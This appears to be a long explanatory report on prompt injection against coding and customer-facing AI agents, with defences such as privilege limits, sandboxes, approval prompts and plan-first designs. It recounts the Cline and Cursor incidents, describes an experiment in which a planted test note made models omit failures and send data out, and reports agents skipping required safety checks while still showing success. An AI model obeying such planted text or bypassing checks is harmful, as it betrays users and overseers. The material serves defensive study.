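Coding agents increasingly work throughout software development, and they read a lot of text written by outsiders, such as bug reports, package documentation and error messages. They often run with the developer's own credentials. An agent that reads public bug reports, can open private code and can reach the internet has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, even if no customer uses it.

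Much of the danger in a pipeline would exist without AI. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) summarises research by the security company Qualys on malicious packages that steal cloud credentials during installation, before the program that uses the packages has run. The theft from Binance also began on developers' computers. Coding agents add to the danger because strangers can mislead them through what they read, and because they may install packages that nobody has checked.

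### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline makes a coding assistant and keeps its source code on GitHub. According to its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline set up an automated job in December 2025 in which Claude read and sorted bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the model could run commands on the machine that hosted the job. The job had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing new versions. A prompt injection in a bug report could therefore have exposed those credentials.

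The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan published the flaw on 9 February, then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, on users' computers. It stayed available for about eight hours. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code or stolen data.

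Cline has not said publicly how the person obtained the token. It presents the bug-report job as the cause, and that is the likely route. Ordinary failures also mattered. Cline left a warning unanswered for more than five weeks, and its check on the deleted token relied on a web page that did not list the active token.

Even so, the case shows that an agent with a clerical job can give an intruder a way to release software to the public. Cline's agent sorted bug reports, and nobody would have described it as part of the release process. If the intruder had wanted to do harm, everyone who installed the tool that morning could have received malware instead of an unwanted assistant.

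### Cursor's stored transcripts

On 29 October 2026, attackers placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The copies were available for about 11 hours and were designed to give the attackers lasting remote access to developers' computers. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected. On most affected computers, errors in the malicious code and missing administrator rights would have prevented a remote login.

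Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the company's investigation traced the breach to an access key Cursor had issued to one of its suppliers, Fireworks AI. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals had broken into Fireworks' systems that month. The investigation found that the stolen key gave read-only access to a store of old records. Credentials in those records let the attackers into some of Cursor's internal services, where they found another credential that let them alter the marketplace.

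The incident involved AI through the records, which CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) identifies as transcripts of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025. Nobody had to mislead a model. A transcript can contain everything an agent read while it worked, including any password in a settings file. A company that keeps transcripts to train models or investigate faults therefore keeps those passwords too, unless it removes them. Cursor had missed some, so a read-only key still led to credentials that allowed changes.

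Cursor and Cline sell tools for writing software, and both incidents put their users' computers at risk. Banning models from live systems would not have protected a company from either incident if its developers used these tools.

### A note planted in a test failure

Text from a live system can also reach an agent used in development. Cypress tests websites by using them as a visitor would. When a test fails, the error message quotes what the page displayed, which on a shop's website includes text that customers wrote. An agent that summarises the failures for developers therefore reads the customers' text too.

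Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, built a small orders page for an experiment. One of its failing tests quoted a long delivery note that began normally, then told the AI agent triaging the failure to leave it out of the summary and send data to an outside address, among other things. Over 55 runs between 8 and 29 November 2026, one of three openly available models acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages (readings of a failed run). The other two acted on it in 12 and 9, though they copied the note into nearly all their summaries.

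Restrictions on the agent's access stopped every attempt, so none had any effect outside the test. The agent had no credentials for Cypress, the team's chat or the servers. It could only read the test run through one restricted service and post a single message through another.

Mikhalev used the same note throughout, so the 95% rate shows how reliably one model followed that note. A different note might have worked more often on the other two models, and an attacker who revised the text after each failure would probably have succeeded more often against all three. He did not test the leading commercial models.

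Repetition adds even less to the evidence about the restrictions, which are ordinary code and block the same request every time. The 177 blocked attempts are therefore hardly more informative than one attempt of each kind. Mikhalev also designed both the attack and the defences, and tested them on a system that nobody uses in production. The restrictions are still convincing, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, whatever a note persuades it to do.

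Mikhalev points out that an agent can cause some of the harm even if its internet access is blocked. For example, a summary that leaves out a failed test can make a faulty release look ready. To prevent this, the shop could have ordinary software copy the list of failed tests directly from the test results and let the model add only the commentary.

Larger studies of coding agents have had similar results. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents, including commercial ones, often act on malicious text that reaches them during routine development work.

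### Separating the agent from the release

Developers can run a coding agent in an isolated environment, such as a disposable virtual machine, that contains a copy of the code and some made-up customer records but no production credentials. If a bug report misleads the agent, the agent can damage that copy but can't log in to production systems. The environment also has to restrict network access, or the agent can still send private code to an outsider. The drawback is that an agent without live data will have trouble with faults that occur only in production.

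The release job should share nothing with any job that reads outsiders' text. After its incident, Cline removed temporary storage from every job that handles publishing credentials and limited any future automation of bug reports to reading, with no ability to run commands. It also replaced long-lived npm tokens with a system in which npm verifies the pipeline's identity at each release, so there is no permanent token to steal or forget to delete.

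This arrangement also has weaknesses. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in npm's system for releases of this kind. The arrangement is still a considerable improvement on a token that works for anyone who copies it, at any time, from anywhere.

Human approval at the release step is useful if the reviewer can see what has changed. A reviewer can properly check 50 altered lines in a refund program, but approving 4,000 lines at the end of the day is mostly a formality. Which actions require approval also matters, since nobody at Cline would have stopped an agent from reading a bug report. It is better to require approval for any change to the pipeline itself, including adding an agent, because such changes are rare and determine who can release software.

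None of these measures stops an agent from writing bad code that looks reasonable, whether by accident or because someone misled it. The organization needs evidence about the program to guard against that.

### What tests and proofs can establish

Tests on chosen inputs take little effort and catch many mistakes, but only those that somebody thought to look for. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent Kimi-K3 wrote its own tests for a file-import service, found and fixed a fault, and finished with 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because it read uploaded files with a setting that is unsafe for untrusted content. The agent had not accounted for that danger in either the code or its own tests.

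Formal verification replaces examples with a mathematical proof. The developers first state a property that the program must have. For the refund program *f*, with *x* the email and *s* the shop's records, they might choose this one: for every *x* and every *s*,

if *f*(*x*, *s*) pays amount *a* for order *o* to card *k*, then

*a* ≤ price(*o*), days since delivery(*o*) ≤ 30, and *k* = card used for *o*

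A proof derives this from the program's code and the rules of the programming language. A proof checker, an ordinary program, then verifies every step. Nobody has to trust the model that writes the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. The result covers every possible email, including wordings that no tester or attacker has thought of. Review is also easier, because the manager can read three conditions much faster than a developer can read the code.

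But the proof shows only that the program meets the stated property. Suppose a customer paid $80 for a jumper, asks for $80 back, and asks again the next day. Both payments meet all three conditions, and the shop has refunded $160. The program is exactly as correct as the proof says it is. The specification is wrong, because it limits each payment instead of the total. (The five-line refund policy in the previous section has the same gap, unless one of its commands happens to check for earlier refunds.) The condition on the amount should be

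*a* + refunds already paid(*o*) ≤ price(*o*)

Even a proof of this property doesn't rule out duplicate refunds, because the property describes only one run of the program at a time. If two emails about the same order arrive at the same moment, two copies of the program may each look up the earlier refunds, find none, and pay. To prevent this, the developers would need to prove a property that covers simultaneous runs, or make the database process refunds for an order one after another.

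A proof also rests on assumptions about everything outside the program, such as that the delivery date in the records is correct and that the payment service pays the amount the program requests. It applies to only one version of the code, so it doesn't protect against someone who steals the release credential and installs another version. The pipeline can reduce that risk by checking the proof again at each release, as long as the attacker doesn't control the pipeline.

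Specifications are hardest to write for the dangers that coding agents most often overlook. A limit on refunds is easy to state, but a rule against showing a customer anything they shouldn't see requires a decision about every field in every record. Nobody can specify what makes a reply to an angry customer sympathetic, though the shop can still prove that the program sending the reply never pays anyone.

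### Fixing a mistake once

AI-written code can be wrong, just as a live model can, but developers can take as long as they like to look for flaws in the refund program before release, without affecting customers. When they find the double refund, they correct one condition and add a test that will catch the bug if it returns. From then on, the program rejects any second claim that would bring the total refund above the price, however the customer words it.

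An agent in design (c) makes a new decision for each email. The shop can collect emails that fooled the agent and improve its instructions, and it may then resist most similar attempts. But the next email will have different wording, and the agent may respond differently even to the same email. Testing before release estimates how often the agent will fail, whereas correcting the program removes a particular failure.

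The program can lose more than an agent until its flaws are repaired. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year, spread evenly. A double-refund flaw in the program works every time, so if staff need ten days to notice and repair it, about 27 attempts succeed, and none after that. An agent that falls for 2% of attempts makes 20 fraudulent payments in the first year, but about 100 over five years if nothing changes. If the program's flaw goes unnoticed for 60 days, the shop makes 164 fraudulent payments, more than the agent would make in eight years. The advantage of fixed code therefore depends on someone watching the payments, releasing a repair quickly, and finding any copies of the flaw that agents have made elsewhere.

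The shop can lose this advantage even if it never puts a model in the refund program. Suppose it lets a coding agent watch the error log, repair the program whenever something fails, and release the new version without approval. A customer's email makes the program fail, and the agent reads the email in the log. A stranger's words can again influence what the shop pays out, this time by changing the program for every customer.

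## How can damage be limited when a model must run live?

The agent in design (c) reads customers' emails and can call the refund tool. Neither filters nor training can guarantee that it will ignore a false instruction, but the shop can limit what a misled agent can do.

### The privilege rule

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. No company would give a random outsider privileged tools, so a model reading that outsider's email shouldn't have them either. The rule came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

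While the agent reads an email from a customer of the refund shop, it should be able to do only what that customer may do, which is see their own orders, ask for a refund and receive a reply. It can submit a refund request, as the customer could on a web form, but ordinary code or a member of staff decides whether to pay, so an injection gets the customer nothing that a plain request wouldn't.

The rule becomes much stricter when the agent reads text from several people. If *P*ᵢ is the set of actions open to person *i*, an agent that has read text from *n* people may take only the actions open to all of them:

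*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

The customer may see the order history but not update the delivery status, and the courier's driver may do the reverse, so an agent that has read both the customer's email and the driver's note can do almost nothing. The Record reports that the rule's author conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The shop can avoid this particular problem by using a separate model call, with no tools, to read the driver's note and return one of a few fixed values, such as "delivered" or "damaged", so that the agent never sees the driver's words.

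It also matters when the privileges drop. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studied this with computer-checked proofs. The proofs cover agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any untrusted text, while a monitor made of ordinary software allows or denies each tool call. Dongol compares such an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Let *A*(*s*, *x*) be what an attacker observes when the user's private data is *s* and the attacker sends *x*, and let *R*(*s*, *x*) be the same for the twin. The agent is secure if, for any two possible values *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the private data,

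*A*(*s*₁, *x*) ≠ *A*(*s*₂, *x*) for some *x* implies *R*(*s*₁, *y*) ≠ *R*(*s*₂, *y*) for some *y*

An injection must not reveal anything that an ordinary email couldn't. Suppose an assistant's owner has told it to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injection makes the assistant send the calendar, it still passes this test, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same reply. It fails if an injection makes it add a password reset code to the reply.

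Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could make it call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. If the agent instead loses its sending tool only after reading a hostile email and then a secret, the injection in the email can make it send the secret before the tool is withdrawn.

The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection. It covers data leaks but not false refunds. A monitor that refused every call would also satisfy the theorem, so a company has to check separately that the agent still does its job. The agent in (c) has to reply after reading an email, so the shop can't withdraw the reply tool and has to rely on narrower limits, such as allowing replies only to the address on the account.

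### Limits in ordinary code

The shop can make many harmful refunds impossible by limiting what the refund tool accepts. The tool in (c) takes only an order number and an amount from the agent. Other software supplies the customer's identity and the original card, then checks the 30-day limit, the price and any earlier refunds. The agent can't send money to a stranger's card because the tool has no field for a card number.

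The agent must not supply the customer identity used to authorize its actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a furniture shop whose customers might persuade a poorly built chatbot to return somebody else's order. The paper suggests asking for the customer's credentials when the chatbot tries to act, or restricting the session to that customer's data.

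A check limits damage only if the agent can't bypass it, and agents sometimes bypass checks without any attacker telling them to. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks with a required safety step, such as scanning a report for sensitive information before uploading it. They then made the safety step fail, as it would if the scanning service were down. In 41 of the 249 such runs that ended normally (16%), the agent carried on without the protection. When failures occurred at random points instead, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. The agent still completed the task in 39 of those 50 cases, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen a success.

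Ma and colleagues then moved the requirement into the software that carries out the sensitive action. They recorded no loss of protection in 576 runs with this enforcement, compared with 97 violations in 288 runs without it. Their software rechecks the conditions immediately before acting because a permission can expire or a file can change after the agent has made its plan.

In (c), an agent told to run a fraud check before every refund may skip the check when the service is unavailable. If the refund tool itself requires a recent fraud-check result for that order, the agent can only wait or pass the email to staff. Honest customers then also wait whenever the service fails. Ma and colleagues recovered some of the lost work by helping the agent find another route that met the same conditions. For one model, this raised the share of tasks completed with protection intact by 22.2 percentage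 points.

### Isolation

Isolation limits what an agent can access if it is misled. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate question from filtering, which is meant to control what reaches the agent. The usual way to isolate an agent is to run it in a sandbox, an environment that contains only the files, network connections and credentials a task needs.

In August, Willison (2026) endorsed sandboxing, along with monitoring and tight limits on outgoing connections, for any unattended coding agent that might attract an attacker. He was commenting on a failure of Claude Code's auto mode, which, unlike a sandbox, relies on a classifier to judge which of the agent's commands may run. The classifier had allowed a command that started malware, then blocked the command Claude issued to stop it.

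The agent in (c) needs no command line, general web access or database password. The shop can handle each email in a fresh environment, with a credential that gives access only to that customer's orders and expires when the agent has finished, so text planted in one email can't affect the next customer. But isolation protects (c) less than it protects a coding agent, because a false refund goes through the refund tool, which the sandbox has to leave open. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes sandboxes as high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured. This is a small burden for an agent with four tools, though a serious one for a general assistant.

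### Approval by people

Asking a person to approve each action works as long as the person pays attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic test that used commands known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a vendor's blog, reports that people stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier stopped 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, so an independent test would be useful, but it is unsurprising that people catch fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulate.

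*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found somewhat better results among 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| How permission worked | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared |
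|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model chose which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Rules set in advance gave the weakest protection, mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The participants had no money at stake, and some of the unrequested actions looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed. Still, people who were asked to approve each action individually let through four in ten of the unrequested ones, after only 18 prompts.

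Approval prompts are often a poor safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

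The refund shop gets about 274 refund requests a day. A clerk who had to approve them all would soon become as inattentive as the testers were after their fiftieth prompt. If code settles the routine requests and only 15 a day exceed $200 and go to the clerk, the clerk has time to read each one. Ordinary software should supply the price, the delivery date, any earlier refunds and the customer's own words for the approval prompt, because a misled agent may write a misleading summary.

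The approval should also cover one exact action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the monitor records only that the agent may send one message. An injected call then uses that approval to send private data, and the genuine reply fails. If a clerk approves a payment of $240 to the original card for a particular order, the tool should make exactly that payment or none.

### Logs and actions that can be undone

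Logging can help operators stop a series of false refunds sooner, though it doesn't prevent individual ones. David C advises recording the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends recording approvals and denials. Software outside the agent has to write these records, or a misled agent could alter them. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system in which the model only proposes actions and the host program authorises and records them, but the paper states that this offers no formal guarantee of safety.

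For (c), the log should link every refund to the email that led to it, so that staff can check a random sample each morning. The log will contain customers' details, and the Cursor breach showed the danger of storing transcripts that also contain passwords.

The shop can make refunds reversible by holding them for a few days before the money leaves. If each refund waits *H* days, staff can cancel the most recent ones when they discover a theft. Under the cap of $5,000 a day, a theft that goes unnoticed for *D* days then costs at most, in dollars,

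5,000 × max(0, *D* − *H*)

Holding payments for two days cuts the loss from ten days of theft from $50,000 to $40,000. If good logs let staff notice the theft within two days, the shop loses nothing. The hold also makes honest customers wait two days longer for their money. A reply to a customer can't be recalled once it is sent, so the shop might let the agent choose among prepared replies and have ordinary software fill in the order details.

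### Planning before reading

Some designs go further and keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. David C traces this approach to two publications from 2025. One introduced CaMeL, a system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and the other was the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL. Both follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

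Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
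| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted value, and another step combines the values | Change the value for its own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the text and stores its answers under labels | Change a stored answer |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, which can call models without tools | Change the values the program handles |
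| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the query made from the message |

CaMeL follows the fifth pattern. As *SPA* (2026) describes it, a privileged model turns the user's request into code and never receives the values that arise at runtime. A quarantined model interprets untrusted text but can't change the code. The system also checks each tool call against that tool's own policy before allowing it.

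Suppose an employee of the shop asks an assistant to offer a replacement to everyone who reported a torn jumper this week. The privileged model might write:

```
FOR email IN inbox(since = "Monday"):
    torn = ASK_QUARANTINED("Does this report a torn jumper? yes/no", email)
    IF torn == "yes" AND bought_jumper(email.sender):
        offer_replacement(email.sender)
```

A hostile email can make the quarantined model answer "yes", so that the sender gets a replacement for an undamaged jumper. But it can't make the system export the customer list, because the program has no code for doing that.

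This design assumes that a trusted person makes the request that starts the process. Here that person is the employee, but in (c) it is the customer, who may be the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that planning first does not stop injections in the user's own message. If the planning model wrote a new program from each refund email, the customer could control what the program does. The shop has to supply the plan itself, and since its refund policy is the same for everyone, it can use one program written before release. Writing a new program at run time makes most sense when trusted staff make many different requests that involve untrusted material.

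The planning model also needs trustworthy information about its tools. SPA has it plan with abstract tools and match them to the installed ones afterwards, so that a malicious tool description can't influence the plan. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out another drawback of planning in advance, which is that the plan can't account for anything the agent learns only while carrying it out.

### Baya, an agent that writes its program first

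In a compile-then-execute design, a live model writes a program for each request before it reads any untrusted content. Baya applies this design to websites, as Annabella Chow and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, describe in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. Websites make this difficult because a model that has never seen the page can't know what a click will do, such as whether it will open a product or buy it.

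Chow and colleagues therefore gave each website a trusted interface, a documented list of operations such as "search products" and "add to cart". Baya then works as follows:

1. A coding agent reads the user's request and looks up the operations it needs. It has no access to the live site or to the internet.
2. It writes a Python program and tests it against simulated responses.
3. A separate process runs the program on the live site. If the program has to interpret free text, it can call a model that has no tools and returns only a value.
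4. If the program fails, the coding agent receives an error message and may revise the program, up to three times. The message must not contain anything from the site's content, since a product review quoted in an error would reach the planner.

The researchers compared Baya with two agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. One could use only a browser, while the other also had Baya's trusted interface. The completion rates below are averages over three models on 581 tasks, using copies of four kinds of website (a shop, its administration pages, a forum and the code-hosting site GitLab).

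| | Baya | Step by step, browser and interface | Step by step, browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Average time per task | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average model cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |

Surprisingly, the more restricted agent completed more tasks. The interface explains part of this, since adding it to the step-by-step agent helped too. Writing a whole program probably explains some of the rest. When asked for one customer's recent spending, a step-by-step agent did not filter by customer and reported somebody else's figures. Baya's program included the filter, and its tests checked for it. Some of the lead may also come from Baya's models working inside full coding tools such as Claude Code, with time to test and retry, while the other agents stopped after 30 steps.

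Baya's lead over the step-by-step agent with the interface also depended on the model. It was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. On the shop's administration pages, the step-by-step agent beat Baya with both GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The attack figures come from 84 attacks on two of the sites, with a slightly different set of models, and they count any attack that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal. The rate of attacks that achieved their goal was 0% in every combination of agent, model and site except one, where it was 5.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the step-by-step agent that had the interface also resisted every attack. Baya's design is a stronger argument for its security than these figures, because the model that writes the program never sees the attacker's text. This protection extends to untested attacks, provided the interface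 and the error messages work as specified.

Baya sometimes did less useful work under attack. On the forum with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1% of the legitimate tasks in the security test, compared with 91.7% and 100% for the step-by-step agents. It is also slow, taking five and a half minutes, which a customer would notice in a live chat but not when waiting for an email. Much of that time is spent writing and testing code. An earlier version that wrote a simpler structured plan took 82 seconds, but it completed fewer tasks on every site with every model. To reduce the delay, the shop could also save programs and reuse them for similar requests.

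The researchers built the interfaces by hand, and the times and costs above exclude that work. Someone has to redo part of it whenever a site changes. Using an AI agent to build the interfaces would be cheaper, but the agent would have to explore live pages, and an injection there could corrupt an operation that Baya later trusts.

### Three kinds of task

Baya prevents hostile text from adding actions to the program, but not outcome manipulation, in which false or hostile content changes the result of a permitted action, for instance by getting an agent to buy a counterfeit. Chow and colleagues divide tasks into three classes by how much opportunity they give an attacker to do this.

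**Safe.** The user asks for the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200. The program needs no model while it runs:

```
items = search_products("noise-cancelling headphones")
cheap = [i for i in items if i.price < 200 and i.rating is not None]
best = max(cheap, key = rating)
add_to_cart(best)
```

A review that tells AI agents to ignore the budget and buy a $2,000 pair has no effect, because nothing reads the reviews. A seller can still post fake five-star ratings, which would fool a human shopper too.

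**Safe with influence.** A shop manager asks an agent to delete all negative reviews of a product. The program fetches the reviews, has a model without tools label them, and deletes the negative ones. A hostile reviewer might keep an angry review on the site by getting the model to label it positive. The reviewer can't affect other reviews if the program sends each one in a separate call, but might get favourable ones deleted if it sends them all together to save money. Although the program is fixed in both cases, the harm that manipulation can do depends on how the program groups the reviews.

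An executive who asks an agent to read the morning's emails and do whatever they request is giving it a **replan-needed** task. Nobody can write the program in advance, because the steps depend on whether the emails ask for, say, a meeting or a contract. Baya doesn't support such tasks. A safer version would have a model without tools list the requests for the executive, who picks the ones to carry out. Each choice is then a new request from a trusted person, and Baya can write a program for it. The executive has to read the list, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

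An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers suggests that the third class is no obstacle on the web. *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) labelled 860 tasks from WebArena, the benchmark that Baya's 581 tasks are based on. It classed 699 (81%) as safe, 161 (19%) as safe with influence and none as replan-needed. Six annotators judged the tasks by hand, without running an agent. They assumed that every website had a complete and trusted interface, though the forum's actual interface could support only 33% of its tasks.

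The annotators thought that 16% of tasks on the four sites Baya used needed a model, but only 1.8% of Baya's 627 programs called one while running. Many used approximate text matching instead. This gives attackers less to manipulate, but it may also explain some of Baya's errors, since a search for the word "small" will miss a reviewer who writes that the ear cups pinch.

### Does the benchmark resemble real work?

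WebArena's tasks are probably tidier than most real requests. An automatic checker must be able to grade each one, which favours clear instructions with a definite result. Chow and colleagues also left out 42 tasks they considered ambiguous or otherwise unusable, and 31 that involved more than one site. That is reasonable when comparing agents, but people at work often send vague requests and move between an inbox, a spreadsheet and a supplier's website.

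Small mistakes can also cause a program written in advance to fail. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who types "furnture". A compiled program may search for exactly that and report that the shop has none, while a step-by-step agent would see the empty page and try again. They expect step-by-step agents to remain better for sites that change often, open-ended exploration, and work across many sites.

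A rough calculation shows how much the missing class could matter. Suppose a share *r* of a company's real requests are replan-needed, Baya completes none of them, and all the agents otherwise do as well as they did in the test. Baya then completes 0.778 × (1 − *r*) of the total, which equals the 66.7% of the better step-by-step agent when

*r* = 1 − 0.667/0.778 ≈ 0.14

If more than about one request in seven depends on steps written in someone else's text, the step-by-step agent gets more done but carries more risk. No one has published that share for an ordinary office, and it could easily exceed one in seven for an assistant that manages an inbox.

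When a program meets something it can't handle, handing the task to an unrestricted step-by-step agent would make injections possible again. Piet and colleagues prefer stopping and reporting the error, or writing a new program from an error code and the user's clarification. They would also accept a step-by-step agent that starts only after the user agrees and either has read-only access or needs approval for each change.

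The class of a task depends partly on how the refund shop defines it. "Do what customers ask" is replan-needed, because the steps come from each email. "Decide whether this customer wants a refund, an exchange or a delivery update, then follow our procedure for it" is safe with influence, because the shop has written every branch in advance. Most of the attractive features of (c), such as asking for a photograph or offering an exchange, can be written as branches. An email that fits no branch goes to staff.

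## What do security agencies and laws say?

Almost all official advice on live agents is voluntary. The main binding security duty written for AI systems is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers only uses that the law classes as high-risk, and it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Neither the advice nor Article 15 would stop the refund shop from choosing design (d) now, though data protection law would still cover its customer records.

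### Five kinds of risk

The most detailed advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker steals a key that several agents share and can then pose as any of them |
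| Design and configuration | Developers set the system up insecurely | The system checks an agent's permissions at start-up and keeps relying on the answer after it is out of date |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass on each other's failures | One agent invents a result and the others accept it as true |
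| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the logs are in fragments |

The agencies illustrate the privilege category with an invented case about procurement:

1. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start.
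2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and gains the use of the agent's access.
4. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm, because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

This case fits several categories. Reviewing permissions only once is a design fault, the other agents' trust is a structural fault, and the misleading logs are an accountability problem. The categories are therefore more useful as a checklist for one system than as a way to sort incidents. The easiest remedy is at step 1, where the agent could be limited to paying suppliers already on file, up to a fixed amount. The attacker would then gain much less at step 4, whichever tool they had taken over.

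### Which tasks are low-risk?

The agencies want organisations to limit agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to consider simpler solutions for repetitive work, such as dropping a process of little value. The refund shop, for example, might pay every claim under $10 on a genuine order without asking for a reason, which would leave fewer emails to interpret.

The guidance doesn't define a low-risk task, but it recommends classifying each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that test, a capped refund that the shop holds for two days is probably low-risk, but deleting a customer's record is not. The "non-sensitive" condition is harder to meet, because even the agent in design (c) reads names, addresses and purchases. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed retrieved confidential data, so they may already fail this condition.

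The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' remark that agents in infrastructure and defence already support "mission-critical capabilities". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the six, made the same observation about "mission-critical environments" when it announced the guidance (CISA, 2026). An agent could do low-risk work inside a defence ministry, such as sorting meeting requests, but few people would call that mission-critical.

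The guidance recommends more than 100 practices, and many of them also concern actions that are plainly not low-risk. The agencies want several agents to agree on a high-stakes action and a person to approve it, and they want a person to review any request to delete audit records. An organisation that kept its agents to low-risk tasks would have little need for these measures. The agencies seem to be advising newcomers to stay with low-risk tasks while telling organisations that have already gone further how to contain the damage. Because the guidance doesn't separate the two sets of advice, a company could easily treat the second as permission to ignore the first.

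### Equipment that can injure people

Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the valves at a waterworks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other agencies, states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. This is the firmest official statement against a live use of language models. Safety here means physical safety, so the statement would cover a decision to shut down a pump before a pipe bursts.

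The main reason is reliability, since a model can invent plausible information and an operator may act on it. The agencies also warn that AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing, and that its decisions can be hard to explain to an auditor. Models have improved since December 2025, which weakens the first reason more than the other two.

The agencies are more favourable to other kinds of AI than to language models. Industrial companies have used statistical models and machine learning for many years, and a small predictive model near the equipment can spot early signs of a fault in sensor readings. Language models typically belong in the company's business network, where they work on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners prefer that the plant send data out and that the AI system have no standing connection back in. Someone who misleads a language model there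 might get it to write a false maintenance report, but couldn't use it to move a valve directly.

Before choosing AI, an operator should check whether an established technology would do the job. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days in advance and cut downtime by 25%. It also requires false alarms to be rare, so that staff keep paying attention to the alarms. Setting these targets first gives the company a basis for rejecting AI if a simpler technology meets them.

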